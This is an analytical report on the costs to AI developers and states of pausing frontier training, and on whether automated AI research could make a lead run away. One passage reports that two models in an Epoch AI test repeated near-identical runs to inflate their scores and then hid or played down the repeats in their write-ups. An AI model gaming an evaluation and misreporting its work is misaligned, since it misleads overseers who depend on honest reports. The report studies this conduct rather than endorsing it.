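A company can lose sales within weeks, but it can't cut its computing bills that quickly. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it doesn't use it. Customers had committed to far less. In June, Anthropic's contracts for future sales came to about $10.8 billion, less than two months of revenue at October's rate.

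A rough formula gives the time a company can keep going:

months of cash = cash / (monthly bills − monthly sales).

A developer with $10 billion in the bank, monthly bills of $2 billion and monthly sales of $1 billion could last ten months. If sales stopped, it could last five. Such a company might have to end a pause for lack of money while its technology was still close to the frontier.

Anthropic has much more financial room. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand before a share sale that raised another $81 billion, though the company received nothing from any shares sold by existing holders. It could pay the next year's computing bills with no revenue and have about $60 billion left. The strain would come later, because Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first twelve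 months. It signed those contracts expecting rapid growth, and told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet them.

Anthropic could cut some of its computing costs during a pause. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Cancelling would save nothing in a three-month pause and about $11 billion in a twelve-month one, but Anthropic would need to find other chips when it restarted. In the third quarter it also spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. If a halt in training freed enough of its own chips to serve customers, it could let some of the short-term contracts lapse. In a short pause, this saving might offset a good part of the lost sales.

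A long pause would probably also make lenders and guarantors ask for better terms in later deals. One company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

### A three-month and a twelve-month pause

Take a company with Anthropic's October revenue, $6.75 billion a month, and suppose that:

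- without a pause, revenue would grow 5% a month even with rivals racing;
- during the pause, customers' spending falls 3% a month;
- afterwards, the gap in monthly sales closes in equal steps, over six months for the short pause and twelve for the long one.

If t is the number of months since the first delayed model would have gone on sale, monthly revenue in billions of dollars is 6.75 × 1.05ᵗ without the pause and 6.75 × 0.97ᵗ with it. With the pause, revenue is $6.2 billion a month instead of $7.8 billion after three months, and $4.7 billion instead of $12.1 billion after twelve.

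The growth rate is a little below Anthropic's recent pace. Its annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $81 billion at the end of October, or between 7% and 8% a month, and the company expects growth to slow. The 3% is a guess. At the table's harsher rate of 10%, a company would keep 28% of its existing sales after a year, a decline about as steep as the leaders' fall in share on OpenRouter.

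| Lost sales, rounded | Three-month pause | Twelve-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Existing revenue | $2.7 billion | $25.5 billion |
| Expected growth | $4.8 billion | $61.4 billion |
| **Total** | **$7.4 billion** | **$86.9 billion** |
| Total with growth of 2% or 8% a month | $4.5 or $10.5 billion | $47 or $139 billion |
| Total with spending falling 1% or 10% a month | $5.7 or $13.1 billion | $71 or $125 billion |
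| Total with recovery half or twice as long | $4.9 or $12.4 billion | $65 or $132 billion |

For the short pause, the speed of switching and the speed of recovery affect the loss about equally, and both affect it more than growth does. For the long pause, growth matters most because the company misses a year of compounding. The loss rises almost twelvefold when the pause becomes four times as long, so a developer can't estimate the loss from a long pause by scaling up the loss from a short one in proportion to its length.

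Changing one assumption at a time exaggerates the effect of switching, because customers who leave easily can also return easily. If spending falls 10% a month but recovery takes half as long, the losses are $8.8 billion and $95 billion. If spending falls only 1% a month but recovery takes twice as long, the losses are $9.5 billion and $107 billion. A developer with loyal customers may therefore lose about as much as one whose customers switch easily.

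In the central case, sales during the twelve-month pause total $67 billion, slightly less than one year's computing bills. Anthropic could cover the difference, and its other costs, from cash. But by the end of the pause, it would be selling at a rate of $56 billion a year, with annual computing bills rising toward twice that amount. It would then need sales to recover on schedule, or investors willing to wait.

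The value of the company depends on something the table leaves out, which is whether it ever recovers fully. Even $87 billion is only 5% of $1.75 trillion. Suppose instead that the company grows as before but stays behind schedule for good, so that all its future profits arrive late. If investors discount future profits at 12% a year, a permanent delay of m months lowers its value by the fraction

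1 − 1/1.12^(m/12).

If the company fully recovers, a three-month pause would cost it 2.8% of its value, or $49 billion, and a twelve-month pause 10.7%, or $188 billion. If the pause permanently cost the company a fifth of its future profits, the loss would be $350 billion, regardless of the pause's length. So for shareholders, the assumption of full recovery matters more than any other. These losses can't be added to the lost sales in the table, because the share price already includes the sales that investors expect.

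### Can restraint win customers?

Restraint might also bring in business. A bank or hospital may prefer a supplier that has shown it will hold back a dangerous product, and Anthropic has marketed itself partly on its caution. It overtook OpenAI in business customers in April, the month it announced it was withholding Mythos Preview. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to an early focus on business customers, and Claude Code was already growing very fast. No published study seems to compare a developer's sales before and after it showed restraint while controlling for the quality of its models.

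Anthropic's behaviour suggests it doesn't think pausing alone would be worthwhile. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in February that stopping training while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

Caution can also lose a company customers. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government then stopped doing business with it. The company warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned of "political backlash" over its views on safety (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Lawyers list even remote risks in a prospectus, so these warnings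 are not evidence of lost sales. And the Pentagon dispute was about how customers may use a model, not about slowing development.

The better commercial argument for restraint is that it may prevent an accident. Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so the developer could have to bear much of the cost itself. An accident that cut the company's value by a fifth would erase $350 billion, so a three-month pause costing $7.4 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that accident by just over two percentage points.

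## What does a lag cost a state?

Each company would lose less from a national pause than from pausing alone, because its domestic competitors would also have to stop. The country would lose more than if one company paused, because no developer under its law would be left to hold the lead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so the United States could stop for roughly that long before a Chinese developer passed it, or for less if secrets leaked. A lag of a few months would probably do the economy little harm, but it could do more harm in cybersecurity, where an attacker can cause lasting damage quickly.

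### One law for every developer

If a law stopped both OpenAI and Anthropic, neither would lose many customers to the other, but Chinese developers would gain the most. Chan told Congress that Chinese models had already passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent were selling more AI services in emerging markets. Foreign customers who moved to them during an American pause might not come back.

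A state can also sustain a pause for longer than a company can. A developer must pay its computing bills whether or not it trains anything, but a government that ordered a pause could help pay them.

Staff and capital can go abroad. A researcher can move within weeks, and investors can put their money into another country. Companies could also train models in foreign data centres, unless the law covered their operations there. Nobody knows how many would leave if a state halted AI development, because no country with leading developers has ever stopped them all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Few of those countries have a developer near the frontier today, so in the short run, emigrants would be more likely to strengthen an existing rival than to create a new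 one.

A government can exempt its own work from a pause, and its rivals will suspect that it has. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. During an American pause, Chinese officials would have good reason to wonder whether that work had stopped.

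### How long the lead would last

Unreleased models, leaks and the follower's speed all affect how long a paused leader stays ahead. Counting everything in months of progress,

time until overtaken = (measured lag + leader's hidden progress − follower's hidden progress − leaks) / follower's speed,

where a speed of 1 is the follower's pace before the pause. Take a measured lag of seven months. If the follower has unreleased models that are two months better than its public ones, and leaks give it another two months of progress, the leader has three months. If the follower then slows to half its old speed because it has no moving leader to learn from, the leader has six. Against some recent Chinese models, which have been closer than seven months, it would have less.

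The leader may not notice when rivals catch up. In a June 2026 report that Goldstein quotes, Anthropic warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

Theft does more damage during a pause, because the stolen model remains a copy of the leader's best instead of soon going out of date. On the other hand, Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any AI lead short-lived. If they are right, a state that raced would lose much of its lead anyway, so it would give up less by holding back than the size of that lead suggests.

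### Inventing a technology and using it

How much losing a lead would hurt a state's economy depends on how much being first matters. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that it usually matters less than how widely a country uses a technology. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in most industries. In the China Leadership Monitor, he writes that the United States rose between 1870 and 1914 because it adapted machine tools across almost every branch of industry, not because it dominated the major inventions in electricity and chemicals. Germany had the leading chemists, but American industry as a whole became more productive.

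After someone invents a technology, firms in other industries need engineers who know how to apply it, and schools have to train them. Britain did this through evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and the United States later did it through computer science degrees. Productivity rises only as these people spread through the economy, which can take decades. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal*, Ding warns against a policy that concentrates on innovating first in a new industry.

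If Ding is right, a halt in training costs a state much less than a policy that discourages firms from using AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI adds one percentage point a year to the output of a $30 trillion economy. A six-month delay to all these gains would leave output about 0.5% lower, or $150 billion a year. If firms instead adopted AI a fifth more slowly, the shortfall would pass that level after two and a half years and reach about $600 billion a year after ten. A halt in training would delay only some of the gains, since firms could keep finding uses for the models they already had.

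One argument against applying this history to AI is that AI may spread faster. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a discussion of Ding's book (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so fast and could drive its own spread by replicating itself. A factory that bought electric motors had to rearrange its machines and retrain its workers. An AI agent that can learn a job from written instructions requires much less adjustment. Many American businesses already pay for AI models, though paying for a model is a much smaller change than reorganising a company around it.

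Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will become general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can get some idea by counting the fields of technology whose patents mention an invention. Drezner's objection is weak for AI, because people already use it in programming, science, medicine and war.

The Japanese case is also weaker than it looks. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, which Ding attributes to computers spreading more widely through the American economy. David Kang points out that Japan had half as many people as the United States and failed to reform its economy, so it might have fallen short anyway. China, by contrast, has four times as many people as the United States. Ding replies that Japan came close, since its total output reached 71% of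 the American figure, compared with about 65% for China today.

Access is a more serious difficulty, because a country can spread a technology invented elsewhere only if it can get hold of it. The US government briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026. If leading states issue such orders regularly, a country that falls behind will have to rely on older or open models. That would be bearable if the lag were several months, but much less so if it were several years.

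Analysts disagree about whether the United States or China is better at using AI. Ding thinks the United States has the advantage. Choyleva argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* (2026) that China can pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time. Martin Chorzempa, an economist interviewed in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), doubts that China is as far ahead in adoption as many people assume.

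China is a partial test of what a state loses by lagging, because its developers have been months behind the frontier since at least 2023. Nobody has shown that this has held back the Chinese economy, though the technology is so new that only a very large effect would be visible yet. According to Chan, the Chinese company Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

### Cyber defence and weapons

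Economic losses build up slowly, but a rival with better hacking tools can do damage at once. During a pause in training, defenders could still use their existing models to find any flaws those models can detect. The danger comes from hacking skills that models first gain during or after the pause.

Suppose that a new AI skill exposes a class of flaws in common software, and that defenders who have the skill need three months to find and repair them. With a seven-month lead, they finish four months before the rival can attack. Each month of pause takes a month off that margin:

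| Length of pause | Position when the next new skill arrives | How long the rival can exploit the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months ahead | Not at all |
| 3 months | 4 months ahead | Not at all |
| 6 months | 1 month ahead | 2 months |
| 9 months | 2 months behind | 5 months |
| 12 months | 5 months behind | 8 months |

The state is therefore exposed once a pause exceeds four months, well before the rival takes the lead. If leaks have already cut the lead to four months, it is exposed after one month. If the rival publishes its model, defenders can use it too, and the exposure lasts about three months at most, but an intelligence agency would not publish its model. An intruder could also copy secrets or leave hidden ways back into a network, and catching up later would not undo that.

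New ships, aircraft and missiles take years to design, test and build. If AI speeds up their design, getting the AI six months late delays the weapon by about six months at most, in a programme that may last ten years. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics of rapid change, who note that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

Military software can change much faster. In January, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that gave its leading projects six months to produce a first demonstration for users. If armed forces put new software into service that quickly, a six-month lag could matter for planning, intelligence and drones. But it would matter only for tasks that need the newest models, and many military tasks probably don't.

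A state could also suffer from misjudging its position. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A government that wrongly believed it had fallen far behind might act rashly in a crisis.

### States that stopped first

States have held back from developing weapons before, and the record shows both what they lost and how their rivals responded.

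The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, just after finishing a test series. The United States and Britain kept testing, and the Soviet Union started again that autumn. By early November all three had stopped, without a treaty or inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but it did not do so. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a new series that it had prepared in secret, and in about two months it exploded more than 50 bombs, including the largest ever.

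The United States carried out a small underground test two weeks later but didn't test in the atmosphere again until late April 1962. President Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet Union had made substantial gains and that another Soviet series could be dangerous if the West made no progress. The United States nevertheless kept its overall superiority. It had continued building weapons to existing designs throughout the moratorium, roughly tripling its stockpile.

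Like the nuclear test moratorium, an AI pause would leave a state free to use what it had already developed. Kennedy also complained that laboratories couldn't keep their best scientists ready for experiments that might never take place, and AI developers would have the same trouble. But both sides had stopped testing, so for most of the moratorium neither was holding back alone. Foreign instruments could also detect a large bomb test within hours, which is not true of a training run.

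President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, but it then greatly expanded its own programme in secret, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the real cause until 1992.

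The United States lost little that it wanted when it gave up its biological weapons program. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons unreliable, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The greater loss was knowledge, because for nearly two decades American defenders had only a poor idea of which diseases the Soviet Union was turning into weapons.

This is the most worrying of the three precedents for AI. The Soviet Union could hide its work behind civilian activity, as a developer could hide a training run. American restraint also didn't persuade the Soviet Union to stop. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later emigrated to the United States, recalled being convinced that the Americans were still making biological weapons. But the United States gave up less than a state holding back on AI would. Biological weapons had no civilian market and the United States had a substitute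 for them, whereas AI is useful almost everywhere and has no obvious substitute.

**Nuclear tests, 1985 to 1987.** Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused and carried out more than 20 tests while the Soviet Union carried out none. Gorbachev extended the halt several times before Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. The Soviet Union lost almost 19 months of work on new designs, with no visible effect on the military balance. It gained some goodwill abroad and set a useful precedent by letting American scientists install earthquake detectors near its main test site.

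The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing for 19 months while the United States continued, as one state would stop while its rivals continued in a unilateral AI pause. But the Soviet Union already had tens of thousands of warheads, and 20 more American tests could not make them useless. Nuclear weapons were a mature technology by then. AI is improving so fast that a state would lose far more by going 19 months without progress.

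### What American and Chinese officials say they would lose

President Trump has described falling behind in AI as a total loss. Asked on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some guardrails might be possible but gave no details. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving.

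Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, argued in a January memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he also called barriers in testing, contracting and data sharing "operational risks".

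Neither man put a figure on the loss. Hegseth was writing mainly about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, and he named adoption rates among the "decisive variables". That is an argument against slowing military use, and it is little guide to what a state would lose by halting training. The government's actions have been less absolute than Trump's words. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which is odd for a state that believes the winner takes everything.

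At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping warned against creating "new historical injustices" (Ma, 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*). The phrase suggests he fears some countries losing access to the technology more than he fears China coming second. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially on semiconductors. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services and are not aiming for AGI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise describes officials who want widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

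If this is what Chinese leaders believe, a lag of some months at the frontier should worry them less than it worries Trump, and China should find it easier to hold back. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is racing to superintelligence. Goldstein thinks Chinese interest in AI safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. China's spending on factories and robots fits Rendall and colleagues' view, but it doesn't rule out a secret programme to build the most powerful models. American officials could learn very little about what Soviet laboratories were doing from the Soviet Union's public support for the ban on biological weapons.

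## Can a short lead grow by itself?

If AI takes over AI research, the developer with the best AI will speed up first, and a seven-month lead could come to represent years of progress at today's rate. AI did speed up research at the leading companies in 2026, and one outside estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. But followers have not fallen further behind, measured in months. Moonshot's models trailed the best American ones by almost seven months in July 2025 and by less than four and a half months in July 2026.

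### The case for a runaway lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a short lead could grow through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, two projects would be unlikely to make the jump at the same time, and a front-runner a few months ahead would finish before the next one started. If the jump took decades, followers would have time to copy the leader. Bostrom thought a jump lasting months or a few years could end either way.

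In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that automated researchers could make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. His warning that a country a few months behind might never catch up depends on this speed-up. He argued that a lead of one or two years would leave room for safety work, while a lead of one or two months would leave very little.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a larger speed-up than Aschenbrenner's tenfold one. By September 2027, a fictional American company's AI makes about a year of progress in algorithms every week, and its Chinese rival is about two months behind. At that speed, roughly 50 times today's, a two-month lag equals more than eight years of progress at today's pace. With a tenfold speed-up, it would equal 20 months.

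Chips are an obstacle to faster progress, since new factories take years to build. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, studies whether progress could keep accelerating on the chips developers already have, a scenario it calls a software intelligence explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated what would happen once AI could do all AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. By these estimates, Aschenbrenner's scenario of ten years of progress in one is possible but unlikely.

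### What the same lag is worth

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Under steady growth of this kind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

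2^(lag / doubling time).

If the length of tasks AI models can do doubles every 3.6 months, a seven-month lead means the leader's model can do tasks 2^(7/3.6), or about 3.8, times as long as the follower's can. If the leader's model can do 27-hour tasks, roughly the best result METR has reported, the follower's can do seven-hour ones. The ratio will be the same when the leader's model reaches 270 hours and the follower's reaches 70.

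The factor is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which keeps the factor between about 3.4 and 4.5. The task lengths could be too high or too low by 2x or more, but an error that multiplies both models' figures by the same amount doesn't change the factor.

A shorter doubling time makes a lead of the same length worth more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that the doubling time used to be seven months. A seven-month lead was worth a factor of 2 then, and it is worth nearly twice as much now.

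The leader's advantage becomes much larger if growth keeps accelerating. In the simplest example, the leader's capability is 1/t, where t is the number of months left until the leader reaches a limit. A follower three months behind on the same curve has a capability of 1/(t + 3), so the leader is ahead by a factor of (t + 3)/t.

| Leader's months to the limit | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
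|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.25 times |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.75 times |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.32 | 31 times |

The follower is three months behind in every row. If one of two equal rivals paused for three months, it would likewise lose little at the top of the table and a lot at the bottom.

No real developer can follow this curve to the end, where capability would be infinite. Training runs take time, signals need time to cross a chip, and a fixed stock of chips can do only so much work even with perfect algorithms. The leader's curve must eventually flatten, and the follower can then catch up. If the leader's progress stopped half a month before the point where the curve reaches infinity, the leader would be at most seven times as capable as the follower, which would draw level three months later. The leader would have those three months to turn its advantage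 into a more lasting one.

The lag itself grows only if the follower moves more slowly than the leader did at the same stage. The follower might be slower because it has fewer chips to run AI researchers on. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The leader might also keep its best models and methods to itself. But when it sells its models, followers can use them for research, which gives them better AI researchers than they could have built themselves.

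### How fast research gets harder

Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Whether AI progress accelerates depends on whether better AI supplies more than that extra work.

Let r be the number of times AI capability doubles for each doubling of all the research effort spent so far. The next doubling in capability then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one did. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its capability also doubles the effort available, so

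time for the next doubling = time for the last × 2^(1/r) / 2.

Each doubling comes sooner than the one before when r is above 1, but progress slows when r is below 1, even though AI is doing all the work. Davidson and Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2.

| r | Effort needed for the next doubling | Effort available | Time for six doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
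| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 2 times | 140 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 2 times | 58 months |
| 1.0 | 2 times | 2 times | 36 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 27 months |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times | 2 times | 14 months |

Even the central value gives a fairly gentle acceleration, with the doubling time taking more than two years to fall from six months to three. A sudden explosion would require a much higher r, or a large jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Any acceleration may also not last, because r probably falls as algorithms approach the best possible.

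Estimating r requires knowing how fast algorithms improve and how fast research effort grows. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of algorithmic improvement, which imply that the computing needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. These estimates agree less than they seem to, because one is about the cost of training a model and another is derived from prices.

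Research effort is harder to measure. Suppose algorithms double in efficiency every seven and a half months. If effort doubles every year, r is 1.6 and progress will accelerate once AI does the research. If effort doubles every six months, r is 0.8 and progress won't accelerate. Developers don't publish good figures for effort, and it isn't obvious how to combine a brilliant researcher, a new graduate and a thousand chips into one measure. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that researchers should run experiments to settle it.

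### AI in AI research in 2026

AI did best on research tasks with a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these results as speedups in real training, because they depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved.

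Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

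AI's ability to choose the next step in research is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which knew how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's actual choice 64% of the time. The best model five months earlier scored 51%. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So AI can often improve on a researcher's bad decisions but rarely on good ones.

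Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method by themselves (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. They had to match the gain from a recent human-invented method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither had seen the paper on that method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Owen's full report puts Fable 5 at 2%, which is no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical runs so that luck would raise their scores, and hid or played down the repeats in their write-ups.

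One invented method is a small sample, and Epoch chose a successful paper that most human researchers would also fail to match in a few attempts. But other tests of open-ended work also went badly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions. The researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

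The AI company Prime Intellect had AI models compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. No model came up with a fundamentally new method, but Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were far better than the others, including Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results. This somewhat supports the idea that the leader's AI gives it an advantage in research. But Sol was close to Fable 5 in general ability, so a company can apparently be near the front and still have a much worse AI researcher.

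Daily work at OpenAI gives a more realistic measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's agents put in 3.1 working days for every day of human work in the research organisation. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed human intervention. A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for running models.

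In METR's tests, the best public models complete half of tasks up to 27 hours long, but OpenAI's records show its agents completing fewer than half of real tasks a tenth as long. METR's tasks have checkable answers and instructions that a stranger could follow, while real research requests often depend on things that only the team knows. Both measures are rising, but the 27-hour figure doesn't show that a developer can hand over research projects of that length.

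### From faster work to faster progress

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, it asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

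Neither figure shows how much faster the models themselves improve. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time on a project and AI makes it ten times faster. The remaining 60% takes as long as before, so the project goes only 1.6 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Under Amdahl's law, the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Anthropic ran into this limit once Claude wrote most of the code and people could no longer review it fast enough.

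The law also makes the eightfold rise in code a little puzzling. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled what the rise implies. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and every line still needed as much other work as before, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means Claude has sped up other work too, or engineers now write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Anthropic gives examples of such code, including clean-up work that staff had put off for years.

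METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct measurement of overall pace. METR's team spent 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

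The estimate is fragile. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much it supports the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the estimate but concedes that the results from public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

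Epoch AI's public scores fit the figure of 1.4 better than 1.9. The record score rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 174 in November 2026, or about 22 points a year. That is roughly 1.5 times the earlier rate of 14. That ratio is probably a little high because the period ends with an unusually large jump.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect that in 2027 some company will come to prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a slower forecast in May from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gave a better than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

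Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But automating most coding could instead double the pace of research once, without further acceleration, and a single year of faster progress looks the same in both cases.

### Do AI researchers run out of chips?

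AI researchers can think of more experiments than they have chips to run. If progress depends mainly on experiments, extra researchers will soon spend most of their time waiting for chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses staff and computing figures from four AI developers to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for chips. If this elasticity of substitution is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress. One version of the model gave about 2.6. The other, which assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models, gave a figure near zero. The same data therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

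METR's findings give a little evidence on whether a shortage of chips would hold back progress. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) says that growth in research labour at Anthropic has sped up greatly, while growth in computing has not. If chips were already a strict limit, the extra labour would have made little difference, but progress roughly doubled. Davidson concludes that the strongest claims about a chip bottleneck are wrong. He still thinks chips could become a limit later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

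OpenAI describes computing power as a limit on progress that may become more important as other limits disappear. Each of its researchers is running more experiments than ever, but they also have far more chips than in 2025, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to AI. Chips freed from one project are soon used for others. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing its teams used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing.

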